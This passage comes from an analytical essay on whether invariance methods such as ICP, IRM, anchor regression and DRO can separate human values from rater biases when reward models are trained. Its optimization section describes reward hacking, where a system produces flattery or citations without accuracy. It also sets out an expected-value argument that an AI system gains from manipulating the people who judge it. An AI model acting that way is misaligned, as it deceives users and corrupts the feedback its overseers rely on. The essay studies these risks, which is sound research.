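### A bias that is the same everywhere

So far the aim has been to predict ratings. Suppose instead that people value only accuracy, but that raters on every platform respond equally to accuracy and flattery:

rating = accuracy + flattery + noise with variance 1

Accuracy and flattery each have variance 1. On platform 1 the more accurate replies also tend to be more flattering (covariance 0.5), and on platform 2 they tend to be less flattering (covariance −0.5). With unlimited data, ICP's test gives these results:

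| Features used | Best weights, platform 1 | Best weights, platform 2 | Leftover variance, platforms 1 and 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 4 and 2 | discard |
| accuracy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 and 1.75 | discard |
| flattery | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 and 1.75 | discard |
| accuracy, flattery | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 and 1 | keep |

ICP returns both accuracy and flattery, and IRM gives them equal weight. Both methods have worked correctly, because flattery is a causal parent of the rating and adding compliments raises the rating on every platform. They reject a model that uses only accuracy, the feature the developer wants, because accuracy's relation to the rating changes with how much flattery accompanies it.

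The learned score then ranks replies in the wrong order, giving 2 to a reply with accuracy 2 and no flattery but 4 to a reply with accuracy 1 and flattery 3. Data from more platforms of the same kind would only support the same equal weights. A method for removing named shortcuts, such as Ye and colleagues' PRISM, could remove flattery, but only if someone had already decided that flattery should not count.

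### How strong are the biases of real raters?

The best-documented candidate cause is the length of the reply. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed a public dataset called PRISM, which is unrelated to the method of the same name. In it, 1,396 people first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, then rated 29,347 replies from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. They usually saw several replies to the same prompt.

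Of the twelve text features that Chen and colleagues measured, length was most strongly associated with the ratings, although the survey did not ask about it. Among replies to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for the other features, the model that wrote the reply and its position on the screen. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. When the same model wrote both replies, the increase associated with length fell to 1.84 points.

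These are correlations, and longer replies may contain more useful information. Chen and colleagues could not adjust for this properly because they measured information crudely, by counting numbers and capitalized words. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also finds only a modest link between length and the chance that people choose a reply. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a result by Bu and others (2025) that suggests some of the preference for longer replies is legitimate. They tried two ways of weakening the link between reward and length, and both made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters favored the longer reply.

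*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on flattery, with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, participants imagined being in a dispute where online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a randomly assigned reply that sided either with them or with the commenters. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to affirm them or not to. In both experiments, participants rated the affirming replies about 9% higher in quality, and those who received them were less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second.

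So affirmation does cause higher ratings. But calling this a bias assumes that people would want advice that helps them see their own faults, and the ratings don't measure that. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), people preferred replies with a more receptive tone, even when they thought the person asking for advice was in the wrong. They may have a weakness for pleasant wording, or they may reasonably think that someone who has behaved badly still deserves a hearing.

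Other recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than many researchers assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how much replies in three human preference datasets validated the user. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The table shows how often the preferred reply was more validating than the alternative, minus how often it was less validating. The last column covers only conversations in which the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

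| Dataset | All graded comparisons | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. The Chatbot Arena figure in the last column clearly indicates a problem, but the other two figures are much smaller, and one has the opposite sign. The example with equal weights everywhere is therefore too pessimistic about flattery, at least across these datasets.

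### The same ratings fit opposite values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone cannot separate what people value from the mistakes they make, however much data a developer collects. The paper describes a person by a *reward function* R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behavior, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R).

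For any behavior and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. The proof is short, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behavior whatever the person values. In the flattery example, all of these accounts predict the same ratings:

| What raters value | How they turn it into a rating |
|---|---|
| accuracy and flattery | correctly |
| accuracy | they wrongly add a point for each unit of flattery |
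| flattery | they wrongly add a point for each unit of accuracy |
| inaccuracy and insults | they rate everything the wrong way round |

Observing more environments doesn't help, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The problem matters in practice because a system that acts on the wrong account of the person's values can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and others (2017) to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function fits the person's behavior and makes the system's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

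When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. A program that describes any account of a person needs only a short addition to describe the account in the last row, which reverses both the planner and the reward function. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

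Another very simple account says that people value doing whatever they do, and so never make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account would be more complicated because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and a sensible account would have to explain why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and the whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language to measure the length of each account.

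### Which assumptions would separate values from errors?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people value or how they err that can't be learned from observation. The Bradley-Terry formula already assumes that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose the better option more often and their mistakes are random. This is a normative assumption, and a reward model that uses the formula therefore has to treat any consistent preference for flattery as a value, as in the first row of the table.

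Researchers have tried other assumptions. Some build particular biases into the planner, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Others learn the planner from cases where they already know what the person wants. A developer could apply the second idea to ratings by asking people to judge only the accuracy of replies whose accuracy is known. The extra marks for flattering replies would measure the bias, and the developer could subtract it from other ratings. This assumes that flattery distorts judgements equally on questions with no known answer, which is another invariance assumption, about people's errors.

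Looking at how a person reaches a decision may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand against Bob, who is betting confidently. She might call because she wants to win and has worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she might call because she wants Bob to win and his confidence suggests that he has the one hand that beats hers. The calculation behind her call differs between the two cases. But to use that difference, one must know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that is hard to establish for a brain.

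Some readers of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a blog post about the same result, thought a few obvious assumptions would be enough. One argued that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which was evidence against the more absurd accounts of his values. Armstrong replied that ruling out particular accounts is easy, but so many others remain that finding the right one takes a huge amount of additional information. The reader answered that harmful accounts would at least make up a much smaller share of those left.

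In the flattery example, common sense is enough to dismiss the idea that people value inaccuracy and insults. It helps less in choosing between the first two rows, which is the choice that affects how a reward model should treat flattery.

### If biases vary and considered judgement does not

A defender of invariance can reply that raters' biases probably depend on their working conditions. Raters who have time to reflect or know the subject well may be harder to flatter. If considered judgement stays the same across these conditions, a developer can treat them as environments and use an invariance method to remove the bias.

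For example, suppose that hurried raters give flattery a weight of 1, unhurried raters give it a weight of 0.2, and both give accuracy a weight of 1. Flattery and accuracy each have variance 1 and are unrelated in the data. A rule that uses both features needs different weights in the two conditions, but a rule that uses accuracy alone has a weight of 1 in both. IRM would therefore choose accuracy alone. This improves on simply trusting the unhurried raters, whose ratings would still teach a model to flatter a little. (ICP would reject accuracy alone, because flattery adds more scatter to the hurried ratings.)

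This works only if several things are true:

- *Considered judgement must be stable.* If experts want more detail because they can use it, detail will look like a bias, and IRM will tend to discard it.
- *Every bias must vary, and the changes must not cancel.* Suppose that unhurried raters care less about flattery but more about length, so that the two weights go from 1 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 1. If length also has variance 1 and is unrelated to the other features, the best weight on flattery plus length is 0.6 in both conditions, and IRM will keep the sum.
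- *The biased features must be unrelated to the valued ones in the data.* If accuracy and flattery have a correlation of 0.5 in both conditions, the rule that uses accuracy alone has a weight of 1.5 for hurried raters and 1.1 for unhurried ones. The only useful linear score that passes IRM's test is then accuracy minus half of flattery, which penalizes polite replies.

A developer can meet the third requirement by editing replies so that flattery varies independently of accuracy. The first requirement is that whatever stays the same across these conditions is what people value. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and no set of ratings can confirm it.

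Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results partly support the second requirement, because the preference for validation on invalid moral claims was large in one dataset and slightly negative in another. But the datasets differ in raters, prompts and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which condition weakens the bias. An experiment that randomly varied how much time or information raters had would be better evidence. Even such an experiment might not help with a preference for a receptive tone, if people keep that preference however long they think. Raters also differ from one another and change over time, which makes the first requirement harder to meet.

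### What happens when a system optimizes the score

A small shared bias does limited harm as long as a reward model only scores replies that people have already written. The harm can grow when a developer trains a language model to get high scores, because training intervenes on the features of replies, pushing them towards whatever raises the score.

Suppose the learned score is accuracy plus flattery, as before, and flattery is easier to produce. The system has 5 units of effort to spend, and a reply costs

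accuracy² + flattery² / 4

The reply with the highest score has accuracy 1 and flattery 4, for a score of 5. The system could have reached an accuracy of 2.24 if it had put all its effort into accuracy. The score correctly predicts the rating of both replies, so prediction error does not explain the lower accuracy. Correcting for flattery may not solve the problem if raters have other biases, because the system can then exploit those. The subtitle of *Reward Bias Substitution* describes this as redirecting optimization pressure.

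It is less clear how much training amplifies such a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model on the scores of AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness or empathy. They picked values that seemed likely to favor agreement. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down. The effect is modest, but the evidence comes from one small model and from AI scores rather than human ratings.

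Optimization can also produce the evidence for a valued quality without the quality itself. Raters often can't observe accuracy directly, so they infer it from cues such as citations or a confident tone. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer replies as more factual and informative, and they cite work by Hosking and others (2024) showing that people judge assertive replies to be more factual than they are. The causal chain is then

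accuracy → cues → perceived accuracy → rating

Suppose half of all replies are accurate, and that 80% of the accurate replies cite sources but only 20% of the inaccurate ones do. A reply with citations is then accurate 80% of the time, so raters are right to trust it more. If a system learns to add citations to every reply, only half of the replies with citations will be accurate, but raters who don't check the sources will still reward the citations. An invariance method might remove warmth, because it was an effect of the judgement, but is likely to keep citations because they are a cause of the rating.

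A third problem is that the reward model may misjudge replies unlike any in the data. Suppose it is accurate on 999 replies in 1,000 but gives the remaining one a far higher score than it deserves. A test on 100 random replies would miss the fault about 90% of the time. But if a system writes 1,000 replies and returns the one with the highest score, it has a 63% chance of returning a faulty one. Overlap therefore matters more for optimization than for prediction, because an optimizer tends to find the combinations of features that the data lack.

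Finally, a system may be able to change the people who judge it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system uncertain about someone's values can expect to gain from manipulating them. Suppose honest behavior would achieve 10 units of value. The system could instead manipulate the person into wanting something very easy to supply. If that was what the person really valued in such a situation, the result would be worth 500, and otherwise it would be worth 8. Even if the system thinks the first possibility has only a 1% chance of being true, manipulation has an expected value of

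0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 8 = 12.9

which is more than 10. Cheng and colleagues' second experiment shows a mild form of such influence, although nobody had trained the chatbot to seek it. After a conversation with the affirming chatbot, people rated themselves about 25% more in the right than people who had talked to the other one. Influence of this kind can change the average judgement that people reach from the same causes, and then neither ICP's guarantee nor IRM's applies.

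## Do people's judgements respond to the same features in the same way everywhere?

IRM's guarantee covers only environments that meet Arjovsky and colleagues' condition on valid interventions, which requires the average judgement to be the same whenever the features that cause it are the same. For a reward model, replies that are equally accurate, kind and fair must get the same average rating in Lagos as in Oslo, and next year as this year. Raters may be erratic or share a bias, but they must not give a feature more weight in one environment than in another.

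### What people share

Many moral opinions do seem to hold across environments. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, observes that most of us grow up thinking that stealing is wrong and that people should keep their promises. We recognize exceptions, but we usually assume that the correct principles are close to these. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, suggests that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action, and it is hard to imagine that principle varying at all.

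People's survey answers also show some agreement across countries. In the Moral Machine experiment (Awad et al., 2018), people chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Across about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories, people tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old.

Different customs may rest on the same principle. The philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished basic duties, such as keeping promises, from duties that derive from them. Jonathan Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a father whose son expects him to visit London. The son's expectation is sometimes a reason to go and sometimes not. But if the father promised to come, his reason derives from the duty to keep promises, which on Ross's view never varies. Similarly, raters in one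 country may mark down blunt replies because bluntness signals contempt there, while raters in another reward them because it signals trust. Both groups may care equally about respect even though they weigh bluntness differently.

Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar point about physics. A falling apple and a planet seem to have little in common, but the same equations describe both when they are written in the right variables. A developer can hope that moral judgements also follow a regular pattern when described in the right variables.

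*Moral gauge theory*, a speculative blog post, develops this hope into a proposal. In physics, a *gauge* is a choice of description that makes no physical difference. The post treats moral frameworks, such as those that stress fairness or utility, as gauges. Two frameworks can score the same text differently, and an extra mathematical object translates between them. The post proposes building reward functions on whatever the translation leaves unchanged, because all frameworks would agree on that.

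The post takes its equations from electromagnetism, where a change of gauge rotates a complex number φ and leaves only its size unchanged. Half a turn changes φ to −φ. So if one framework gives an act +3 and another gives −3, they agree only on the size, 3, which shows that the act matters but not whether it is good. Other kinds of translation might preserve more, but the post does not specify one, and its author acknowledges that no measurable feedback could show which is correct. The author also accepts that moral frameworks may be too different for any such invariant to exist, and says we should throw out a reward function that lacks one.

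### Features that count differently in different contexts

Dancy defends *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. For example, if something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the usual reason is reversed rather than just outweighed, because looking red is now a reason to believe that the thing is blue.

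Dancy thinks that moral reasons work the same way. It is considerate to wipe the sweat from someone's brow, but this is no reason to do it for a torturer at work. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but can be a reason for it when someone is protesting an intrusive law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark to describe several ways context can affect a reason. The remark's offensiveness may *defeat* its humor as a reason for making it. A receptive audience *enables* the humor to be a reason, and an unduly somber mood *intensifies* that reason.

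Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example of the same kind for chatbot replies. The best level of conciseness is higher for a summary than for a piece of creative writing. They describe the reward as a squared distance from the best level, which a developer could write as

reward = −(conciseness − best level)²

Suppose the best level of conciseness is 8 for summaries and 3 for stories. A summary with conciseness 7 gets a reward of −1, while one with conciseness 4 gets −16. For stories, the two rewards swap.

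A model that doesn't know the task can learn only the average relation, which depends on the mix of requests. If 80% of requests on a platform are for summaries, and conciseness varies equally in both tasks, the conciseness level with the best average reward is 7. If only 20% are for summaries, it is 4. An even mix gives 5.5, which suits neither task. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls such an average a phantom population because it describes no group that exists.

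The task changes the value of conciseness, so its effect, unlike that of the tired users' low marks, doesn't cancel out when raters compare two replies to the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that a prompt's features rarely have a purely additive effect on the reward.

Holism therefore rules out a fixed weight for each feature, but it does not by itself violate the condition for IRM's guarantee. The condition concerns the average judgement given *all* the relevant features, which can include the task. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* reports a similar reply from defenders of moral principles, who say that a fixed rule can govern how context changes a reason. On one reading of Kant, for example, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favor only when the act is consistent with the moral law.

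### Raters who disagree

The Moral Machine experiment found regional differences as well as shared preferences. The researchers sorted countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The participants were volunteers on a website, so they may not represent their countries well. But if such differences are real, they violate the condition, because people in different countries judge the same crash differently on average.

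Developers often pool ratings without recording who gave them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite Siththaranjan and others (2024), who show that averaging over hidden differences between raters is equivalent to a *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each reply wins.

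| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But B has the highest average, so an ordinary reward model will put B first if the data contain each pair equally often. The Bradley-Terry formula fits the data best when each reply's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and a reply with a higher score has more predicted wins. With unlimited data, B's score is 0.31 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

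If C never appeared in the data, the same raters would put A ahead of B by 0.41. So two platforms with identical raters can produce reward models that rank A and B differently, just because one platform's chatbot often writes replies like C. The pooled score differs between the platforms even though each group of raters has the same preferences on both.

### Judgements that change

People also change their minds over time, and a developer has no data from the future. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll and others, 2024) points out that existing alignment methods assume preferences stay the same. It shows that this assumption can lead developers to reward a system for changing what its users want, in ways the users may not endorse.

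For example, suppose a reader rates in-depth news summaries 8 and light ones 6. After a month of light summaries, she comes to prefer them and rates them 9 and the in-depth ones 5. If she gets in-depth summaries instead, her ratings don't change. A system that maximizes her long-run ratings will give her light summaries, because it will eventually get 9s instead of 8s. Each light summary is 2 points worse than an in-depth one by her original standards, but 4 points better by her new ones.

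We can't tell from her ratings which of her standards should count. Carroll and others compared eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences can change, and found that every definition either permitted some undesirable influence or made the system too cautious. Changes that the system itself causes are especially difficult for an invariance method, because the training environments come from before deployment and so cannot contain the new judgements that result.

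### Adding the missing inputs

A defender of invariance can respond to all these problems by giving the model more information. If the best level of conciseness depends on the task, the task should be an input. If raters disagree, the inputs should include facts about each rater, and if opinions change, the date and a record of what each rater has seen. A rule that uses all this information may be the same everywhere, even if no simpler rule is.

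This is a strong reply. In the conciseness example, adding the task solves the problem because task and conciseness together determine the reward on every platform. In the example with three replies, a model that knows which group a rater belongs to can predict every choice. Some changes of opinion also fit the reply. A rater who lowers a mark after learning that a cited study was fraudulent is applying the same standard to new information.

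Statisticians have long used models of this kind. Yao and colleagues review methods that replace fixed weights with a function that computes the weights from the context. The same function applies in every context, even though the weights vary.

A general philosophical argument also supports the reply. Most philosophers accept *supervenience*, the principle that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* explains that if there are any moral truths, supervenience seems to guarantee that some moral generalizations hold without exception. The corresponding claim about ratings is that if two average ratings differ, the texts, the raters or their circumstances must differ too, so some invariant rule always exists, given enough inputs.

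### Can anyone finish the list of exceptions?

In moral philosophy, *generalists* hold that moral thought depends on principles, and *particularists*, such as Dancy, deny this. Generalists can deal with exceptions by adding them to the principle. For example, a promise is a reason to act, but perhaps not if the promised act is immoral, so generalists can limit the principle to promises to do something that isn't immoral. Perhaps a promise made under duress doesn't count either, so they can add that exception too.

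Dancy objects that the absence of duress is not itself a reason to keep a promise, but only allows the promise to be a reason. In his view, the long formula is no longer a reason but a guarantee that it contains one. This distinction matters little to a developer, who needs to predict the judgement and can use both kinds of fact as inputs. It matters more that, as Dancy also remarks, there is no obvious point at which to stop adding exceptions. A reward model that lacks one exception may work well until it meets a case where that exception applies, and the training data can't show how many exceptions are missing.

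Wise people can reliably judge new kinds of cases, and Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that this is possible only if morality has a regular pattern, with a finite number of reasons and of facts that can enable or defeat them. They call this view "generalism as a regulative ideal", according to a review of their book *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *Should Generalism Be Our Regulative Ideal?* (2015) replies that their assumptions make the claim too controversial, and that particularism gives a more defensible account of sound practical reasoning.

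*Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* also reports that some critics think McKeever and Ridge overestimate how far practical wisdom extends. On one such view, moral wisdom is a skill that works in many circumstances but can fail in completely new ones. The paper also describes Richard Holton's proposal that a principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If Holton is right, a rule with a finite list of exceptions will always miss some cases. So the argument for a finite list assumes that good judges can handle unfamiliar situations, which is close to what a developer wants to prove about a reward model.

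If anything can be a reason in a suitable context, as particularists hold, pain seems no more important than the color of someone's shoelaces. Some particularists reply that pain is a *default reason*, meaning that something must explain why pain is not bad when it isn't, but no further explanation is needed when it is. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that all but the most deflationary ways of drawing this distinction are either implausible or don't help the particularist. On a deflationary reading, "pain is bad" is only a reminder that pain has often been bad and may well be bad again. Similarly, a pattern in preference data gives a developer some reason to expect the pattern to continue, but no guarantee.

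This debate is about which moral reasons exist, but IRM's guarantee depends on how people judge. People might follow regular rules even if morality has none, or judge erratically even if morality has rules. Reward models could also still succeed if particularism is true. Dancy compares moral understanding to knowing the word "and", which competent speakers use in many ways that have no common core. A model could acquire a similar competence from examples. But if moral competence works like this, an invariant list of causes does not explain it, and a theorem about such a list cannot guarantee that the competence will extend to new cases.

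### What more inputs cost

Every new input increases the number of combinations the data should cover. Suppose a developer describes replies by ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 combinations. Five tasks, 20 types of rater and four periods make 400 contexts, so there are 409,600 combinations of features and context. A dataset of 50,000 ratings can include at most about 12% of them.

The developer can reduce this number by assuming that context has simple effects. For instance, each feature might have a basic weight, which each task, type of rater and period shifts by a fixed amount. The developer then has to estimate only 270 numbers, but must assume that being a doctor changes the weight on detail by the same amount for every task and period. This is another invariance assumption. Yao and colleagues explain that some such structure is unavoidable if each observation may have its own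 parameters. They also warn that a large dataset is not enough if it covers too few distinct contexts.

An extra input can also be useless without overlap, as it was when Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave their reward models each rater's objective. When the input is the date, the data never include future dates, so the developer has to assume either that dates don't matter or that past trends will continue.

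Adding inputs can also increase the number of environments that Arjovsky and colleagues' linear theorem requires. In an earlier example, the model received ten numbers and kept five combinations of them, which required seven environments. Suppose the developer adds three context variables and the product of each with each of the ten original numbers, for a total of 43 inputs. Keeping five combinations would then require 47 environments, and keeping 20 would require 26.

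Finally, adding an input can make the test of invariance meaningless. To check whether people in two countries judge by the same rule, a developer needs cases from both countries with the same inputs. If the country is an input, there are no such cases. Under Arjovsky and colleagues' definition of invariance, for squared error, average judgements have to match only at values of the representation that occur in both environments. A representation that includes the country has no such values, so it passes even if people in the two countries judge by different rules.

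If the country is an input, IRM can fit a separate rule for each country and still fully meet its constraint. This produces the same result as ordinary training with the same input, and it gives no information about how people in a new country will judge.

The extreme case is a model that receives each rater's identity and the exact time of each rating. No combination of inputs occurs twice, so the invariance holds but doesn't help predict anything new. The universal generalizations that supervenience guarantees have a similar defect. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* reports that particularists and generalists both refuse to call them moral principles, because they include irrelevant details, amount to enormous lists of cases, and explain nothing.

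The reply can therefore succeed only if the inputs include enough context to make people's judgements stable, but not so much that the same combinations of inputs fail to recur in new environments. Supervenience does not imply that such a set of inputs exists. A developer would need evidence for it from the people and tasks in question.

### A value whose weight really varies

Suppose a developer lacks the right context variable, and people in two countries care about both the accuracy of a reply and its candor, meaning its willingness to say unwelcome things. Their judgements follow the rule

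judgement = accuracy + k · candor + noise with variance 1

where k is 1 in country 1 and 0.2 in country 2. Accuracy and candor are unrelated and each has variance 1.

Consider a score that gives accuracy weight *a* and candor weight *c*. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear rule is invariant only if IRMv1's slope is zero in every environment. In this example, that means

a(a − 1) + c(c − k) = 0

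in both countries. Subtracting one country's equation from the other's leaves 0.8c = 0, so candor must have a weight of zero. Accuracy can then have a weight of 1 or 0, and IRM chooses 1 because it gives a lower error. IRM therefore discards candor as a spurious feature, although people in both countries value it.

This example uses the same numbers as the earlier one of hurried and unhurried raters, with candor in place of flattery. Discarding flattery removed a bias, but discarding candor removes something people care about. Because the ratings are statistically identical, a method that uses only features and ratings can't distinguish a varying value from a varying bias.

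Arjovsky and colleagues' linear theorem even covers this case, because it allows other features to be related to the noise in any way. If accuracy is the stable cause, people's concern for candor becomes part of the noise, and the guarantee still holds but applies only to accuracy.

The table compares IRM's rule with the rule that ordinary training learns from equal amounts of data from both countries, which gives candor a weight of 0.6. The last three rows are new countries.

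| Weight people give candor (k) | Mean squared error, IRM | Mean squared error, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (country 1) | 2.00 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 (country 2) | 1.04 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| −1 | 2.00 | 3.56 |

Ordinary training predicts better than ignoring candor wherever k is above 0.3, which is half the average weight in the training data. If k can be anywhere from −1 to 1, ignoring candor has the lower worst-case error (2.00 against 3.56), but if k always lies between 0.2 and 1, ordinary training does (1.16 against 2.00). IRM drops candor in both cases because its constraint depends only on whether the weight varies, regardless of how far or in which direction.

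Other invariance methods give different results for candor. ICP rejects every set of features, including accuracy and candor together, because no single rule fits both countries. The developer can at least infer from this that one of the assumptions is probably false. V-REx keeps candor with a weight of 0.6, because the rule learned by ordinary training has the same error in both countries.

Dropping candor does more harm when a developer trains a system on the score. Suppose, as in the flattery example, that the system has 5 units of effort and a reply takes accuracy² + candor²/4 units. The table shows how much the best reply under each score is worth to people in each country, by their own weights.

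| Score the system maximizes | Accuracy | Candor | Worth to country 1 | Worth to country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM's (accuracy alone) | 2.24 | 0 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Ordinary training's (accuracy + 0.6 · candor) | 1.43 | 3.44 | 4.87 | 2.12 |

The best possible reply would be worth 5 to people in country 1 and 2.41 to people in country 2. With the reply that maximizes IRM's score, people in country 1 therefore get less than half of what they could have had, while people in country 2 lose very little. But in a country where k is −1, that reply would be worth 2.24, while the reply that maximizes ordinary training's score would be worth −2.00. Discarding a value whose weight varies protects people who might object to it, but those who hold it most strongly lose out.

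## What can be guaranteed if only part of human judgement is invariant?

IRM drops candor because its weight varies between countries, and would do so even if the variation were small. A developer may know more, for example that changes will probably stay within some range, or that countries differ in one weight and agree on the rest. Such knowledge can support guarantees that are weaker but keep more of what people value.

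### Shifts up to a chosen size

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, observe that real changes are seldom arbitrarily large, so a rule that protects against all of them gives up more accuracy than it needs to. Their method uses an *anchor*, a variable that influences the data but that nothing else in the model influences. If the anchor is the platform, and a rule's error on a conversation is the judgement minus the prediction, the method minimizes

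(average squared distance of errors from their platform's mean error) + γ · (average squared mean error of the platforms)

At γ = 1 this is ordinary training. A larger γ penalizes rules that score replies too high on one platform and too low on another. For linear models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this sum equals the worst-case squared error over a set of *shifts*, changes that add some amount to a variable without altering the rest of its equation. The set contains shifts up to √γ times as strong as those among the training platforms.

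In the running example, suppose accuracy and the judgement noise each have variance 10 on two platforms, and warmth is the judgement plus noise of variance 1. Users write 1 unit more warmly than their judgement warrants on platform 1, and 1 unit more coldly on platform 2. Anchor regression then gives warmth a weight of 10/(11 + γ) and accuracy the rest of the total weight of 1. With γ = 9, both weights are 0.5, and the guarantee covers shifts of up to 3 units. The table gives mean squared errors.

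| Shift in warmth | Ordinary training (γ = 1) | Anchor regression (γ = 9) | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 2.75 | 10 |
| 1, as in training | 1.67 | 3.00 | 10 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 10 | 70.4 | 27.8 | 10 |

No linear rule has a worst-case error below 5 for shifts of up to 3 units. Accuracy alone is the better choice only when the shift exceeds about 5.4. The developer has to choose γ, which means guessing how far new platforms will depart from the old ones.

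The causal rule isn't always safer than ordinary training. In one of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples, the shift affects a hidden variable that influences both the feature and the outcome, and the causal rule does worse at every strength of shift. Hidden differences between raters could have the same effect.

Anchor regression also allows the judgement itself to shift, which IRM's condition forbids. For example, raters in one country might mark every reply a point higher. But it protects only against shifts in directions along which the training platforms differ. If they differ in warmth but not in length, no value of γ protects against a shift in length. The weights in every equation must also stay the same. If warmth reverses its sign, the rule with γ = 9 has an error of about 33, compared with 10 for a rule that uses accuracy alone. The guarantee also doesn't cover a country that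 gives candor a different weight.

### The worst case in a known set

*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) can handle different weights, provided the developer can specify a set of distributions that includes them. For m known groups of raters, the model minimizes

the largest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₘ

where each R is the model's risk in one group. The risk on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of these numbers, so it can't exceed the largest.

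In the two countries from the earlier example, candor had a weight of 1 and 0.2. If 90% of the ratings come from country 1, ordinary training gives candor a weight of 0.92, with an error of 1.01 in country 1 and 1.52 in country 2. DRO gives it a weight of 0.6, with an error of 1.16 in both, so the developer can be sure of an error of 1.16 for any mixture of the two populations. That guarantee doesn't extend to a third country where the weight is −1, and the error there is 3.56. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) reprints DomainBed results that show the same limit. When the link between color and label reverses in Colored MNIST, group DRO has 10.0% accuracy, the same as ordinary training.

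*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the group version to language models. It looks for the model that maximizes

(average reward of the worst-off group) − β · (distance from the original model)

and turns this into a DPO objective that concentrates on the group with the largest loss. That choice can backfire when one group is erratic. Suppose two groups judge the same pairs of replies, and the second picks at random. The Bradley-Terry penalty for random choices is lowest, at 0.69, when all replies get the same score. Any other scores raise the second group's penalty, so the robust solution is to score everything equally, even if the first group is perfectly consistent.

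When nobody has recorded the groups, a developer can instead consider every distribution within some distance ρ of the training data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimize

max E_P[DPO loss], over all distributions P within distance ρ of the training distribution

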